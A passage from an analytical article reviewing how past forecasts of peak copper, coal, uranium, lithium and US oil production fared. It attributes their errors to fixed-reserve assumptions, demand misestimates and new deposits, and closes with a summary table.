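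A peak forecast can also include technology and price directly. Researchers at the Colorado School of Mines combined a peak model with estimates of how much copper becomes available at each cost. According to Ames Lab, they forecast a later peak than most recent assessments did.

Older copper forecasts suggest that treating reserves as a fixed stock has been a bigger problem than overestimating demand. Hunt, Romero and colleagues (2021), in *Copper demand forecasts and predictions of future scarcity*, tested nine models. They ran seven over the periods the models were originally used to forecast, and applied two newer ones to past years. Five of the seven overestimated demand. Four of the nine treated reserves as fixed, and all four wrongly projected that copper reserves would run out, whether their demand forecasts were too high or too low.

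Copper reserves kept growing, as they had between the 1970s and 1994. Nickless and colleagues cite USGS reserve estimates of 310 Mt for 1996 and 690 Mt for 2014. Mines extracted about 260 Mt over that period, so companies must have added roughly 640 Mt to reserves.

The 2014 copper forecast avoids part of this mistake because it uses resources instead of reserves. That choice matters because, in the 2026 estimate of copper's upper limit, resources could support more than twice the output that reserves could. But the 2014 forecast still assumes a fixed total, and Congo has already exceeded its share of that total.

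### Coal forecasts that peaked too soon

Forecasters expected coal to peak early for different reasons. Patzek and Croft (2010), in *A Global Coal Production Forecast with Multi-Hubbert Cycle Analysis*, added together several Hubbert curves fitted to past production. They forecast that world output would peak in about 2011, at 160 exajoules a year, and return to its 1990 level by 2037. Instead, output rose from a little under 8 billion tonnes in 2011 to about 9 billion in 2025.

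The main error was in the fitted curves, which could include only coalfields with a production history. Patzek and Croft treated some large undeveloped regions separately and thought it unlikely that new mines would reverse the predicted decline. China then greatly expanded mining in Xinjiang, a western region that had produced relatively little coal before 2010.

Mohr and Evans's 2009 study provides a cleaner test because they ran their own model with different totals. The model put peak coal in 2010 with 700 billion tonnes, their total from Hubbert linearisation, and in 2048 with 1,243 billion tonnes, the total based on reserves. Their best guess used 1,144 billion tonnes and put the peak in 2034 by weight, or in 2026 by energy content. The forecast from the linearised total has clearly failed, while the other two are still possible. For coal, reported reserves have so far been a better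 guide than the trend in past output.

A larger total did not guarantee a later peak, however. Mohr and other colleagues used a total of 1,161 billion tonnes, or 22,406 EJ, in the 2014 coal forecast that Nickless and colleagues describe. This was slightly more than the best guess of 2009, yet the forecast peak by energy content came earlier, in 2020 instead of 2026. Giurco and colleagues had also expected the peak before 2020.

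China's growth is the most likely reason for the earlier date. Chinese output rose from 1 billion tonnes a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2012, when China produced about half of the world's coal. But in the forecast, China had only 22% of the world's total, about 257 billion tonnes including coal already mined. That equals 64 years of production at the 2012 rate, and faster growth would use it up sooner. When Chinese output peaked in the model, growth in Australia, India and the United States could not make up the difference.

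The forecast peak was 245.8 EJ, or about 12.7 billion tonnes at the average energy content of the assumed total. Actual output in 2020 was about 7.7 billion tonnes. The forecast was far too high for 2020 and wrong about the date of the peak. The World Nuclear Association's 2009 uranium forecast was also much too high because demand grew more slowly than expected.

Chinese coal output fell from about 4 billion tonnes in 2013 to 3.4 billion in 2016, when demand was weak and the government closed mines and restricted working days. It recovered to 3.9 billion in 2020 and reached about 4.8 billion in 2025. Treating the 2013 high as a peak caused by depletion would have been the same mistake as treating uranium's decline after 2016 as permanent.

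Slower demand also delayed depletion. If world output had grown evenly from 8 billion tonnes in 2012 to 12.7 billion in 2020, mines would have extracted about 85 billion tonnes over those eight years, but they extracted about 63 billion. The shortfall equals about five years of Chinese production, so if most of it was in China, weak demand alone could have moved the Chinese peak from 2020 to about 2025. The forecast may still be right about how much coal China can mine in total, but it assumed too fast a rate of extraction.

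Tao and Li (2007), in *What Is the Limit of Chinese Coal Supplies*, made the opposite error by underestimating output. They also used a Hubbert curve, and expected Chinese production to peak between 2025 and 2032 at 3.3–4.5 billion tonnes a year. Output had passed the top of that range by 2023. The peak may still come when they predicted, since that period has only just begun.

### Where a forecast of decline held up

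Resource estimates can also be much too high, as they were for British coal. Nickless and colleagues note that Britain's reserve figures fell sharply only after the country had mined 87% of the coal it would ever produce. A forecaster who relied on the earlier figures would have expected far more coal than Britain went on to mine.

Several bell-shaped curves, including Hubbert's, fit the record of British coal production reasonably well. But the fits described by Nickless and colleagues use data from both the rise and the decline, so they do not show that anyone could have predicted the decline from the early data. Nor do they show why production declined, because customers also switched from British coal to oil, gas and imported coal.

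Hubbert's forecast for American oil is a better example of a successful forecast. In 1956 he predicted that production would peak between about 1965 and 1970, depending on which of two estimates of the total resource was correct. Production peaked in 1970 and then declined. Cathles credits the method with about 30 years of good predictions, until horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing made it practical to extract oil from shale. US output has since passed its 1970 level.

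Hubbert had the advantage of studying a mature industry in a country that companies had already explored heavily. His larger total happened to be close to what conventional fields could yield, and for decades no new technology greatly increased that amount. Copper in Congo, coal in western China and uranium in Kazakhstan did not meet those conditions.

### The errors side by side

| Mineral and area | Forecast | Key assumption | Outcome | Main source of error |
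|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, world | Dittmar, 2011: peak of 58 kt around 2015 | Ten years per deposit, with too few new mines to replace losses | About 64 kt in 2025 | New Kazakh mines and some longer-lived deposits |
| Uranium, world | World Nuclear Association, 2009: peak of 85 kt in 2025 | Company plans and long mine lives | About 64 kt in 2025 | Too much demand, and planned mines that did not open |
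| Copper, world | Northey and colleagues, 2014: peak of 25.3 Mt in 2030 | Fixed total of 2,097 Mt | About 23 Mt in 2025, close to the projected path | Peak not yet tested; some national totals too low |
| Copper, world | International Copper Study Group: 28.3 Mt in 2017 | Announced mines open as planned | 20.4 Mt in 2018 | Capacity treated as output, and late projects |
| Copper, Chile | Cochilco: peak of 7.62 Mt in 2028 | New projects more than replace ageing mines | About 5.4 Mt in 2025; peak forecast now 6.06 Mt in 2033 | Late projects and declining old mines |
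| Coal, world | Patzek and Croft, 2010: peak of 160 EJ in 2011 | Past production reveals the total | Higher output in 2025 than in 2011 | Fitted curves that missed new coalfields |
| Coal, world | Mohr and colleagues, 2014: peak of 245.8 EJ in 2020 | Fixed total and rapid growth in China | Much lower output in 2020, followed by growth | Demand |
| Coal, China | Tao and Li, 2007: peak of 3.3–4.5 billion tonnes in 2025–2032 | Fixed total and a Hubbert curve | About 4.8 billion tonnes in 2025 | Maximum output too low; date not yet tested |
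| Lithium, Australia | Giurco and colleagues, 2012: peak of 15.8 kt in 2015 | Fixed total of known resources | Several times that output since | New ore and much higher demand |
| Oil, United States | Hubbert, 1956: peak around 1965–1970 | Fixed total of conventional oil | Peak in 1970, passed decades later | Shale technology, after a long success |

Mine life was the main assumption only in the uranium forecasts. The copper and coal forecasts erred more often in their assumptions about new mines, demand or the size of the resource. Mine life still affects how many replacement mines the copper industry needs.

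These examples show that the same errors occur in several industries, but not how often. Forecasts with early or alarming dates attract more attention, and their failures become obvious sooner, while the forecast that copper will peak in 2086 can't be checked yet. The rows are also not independent, because Mohr worked on the copper, lithium and 2014 coal forecasts, and all three use his model.

To measure how often each error occurs, a researcher would have to collect every forecast published in a set period, including the obscure ones, and score them all after the same number of years. Hunt and colleagues took a step in that direction by testing nine copper models, but they chose which models to test and covered only one metal.
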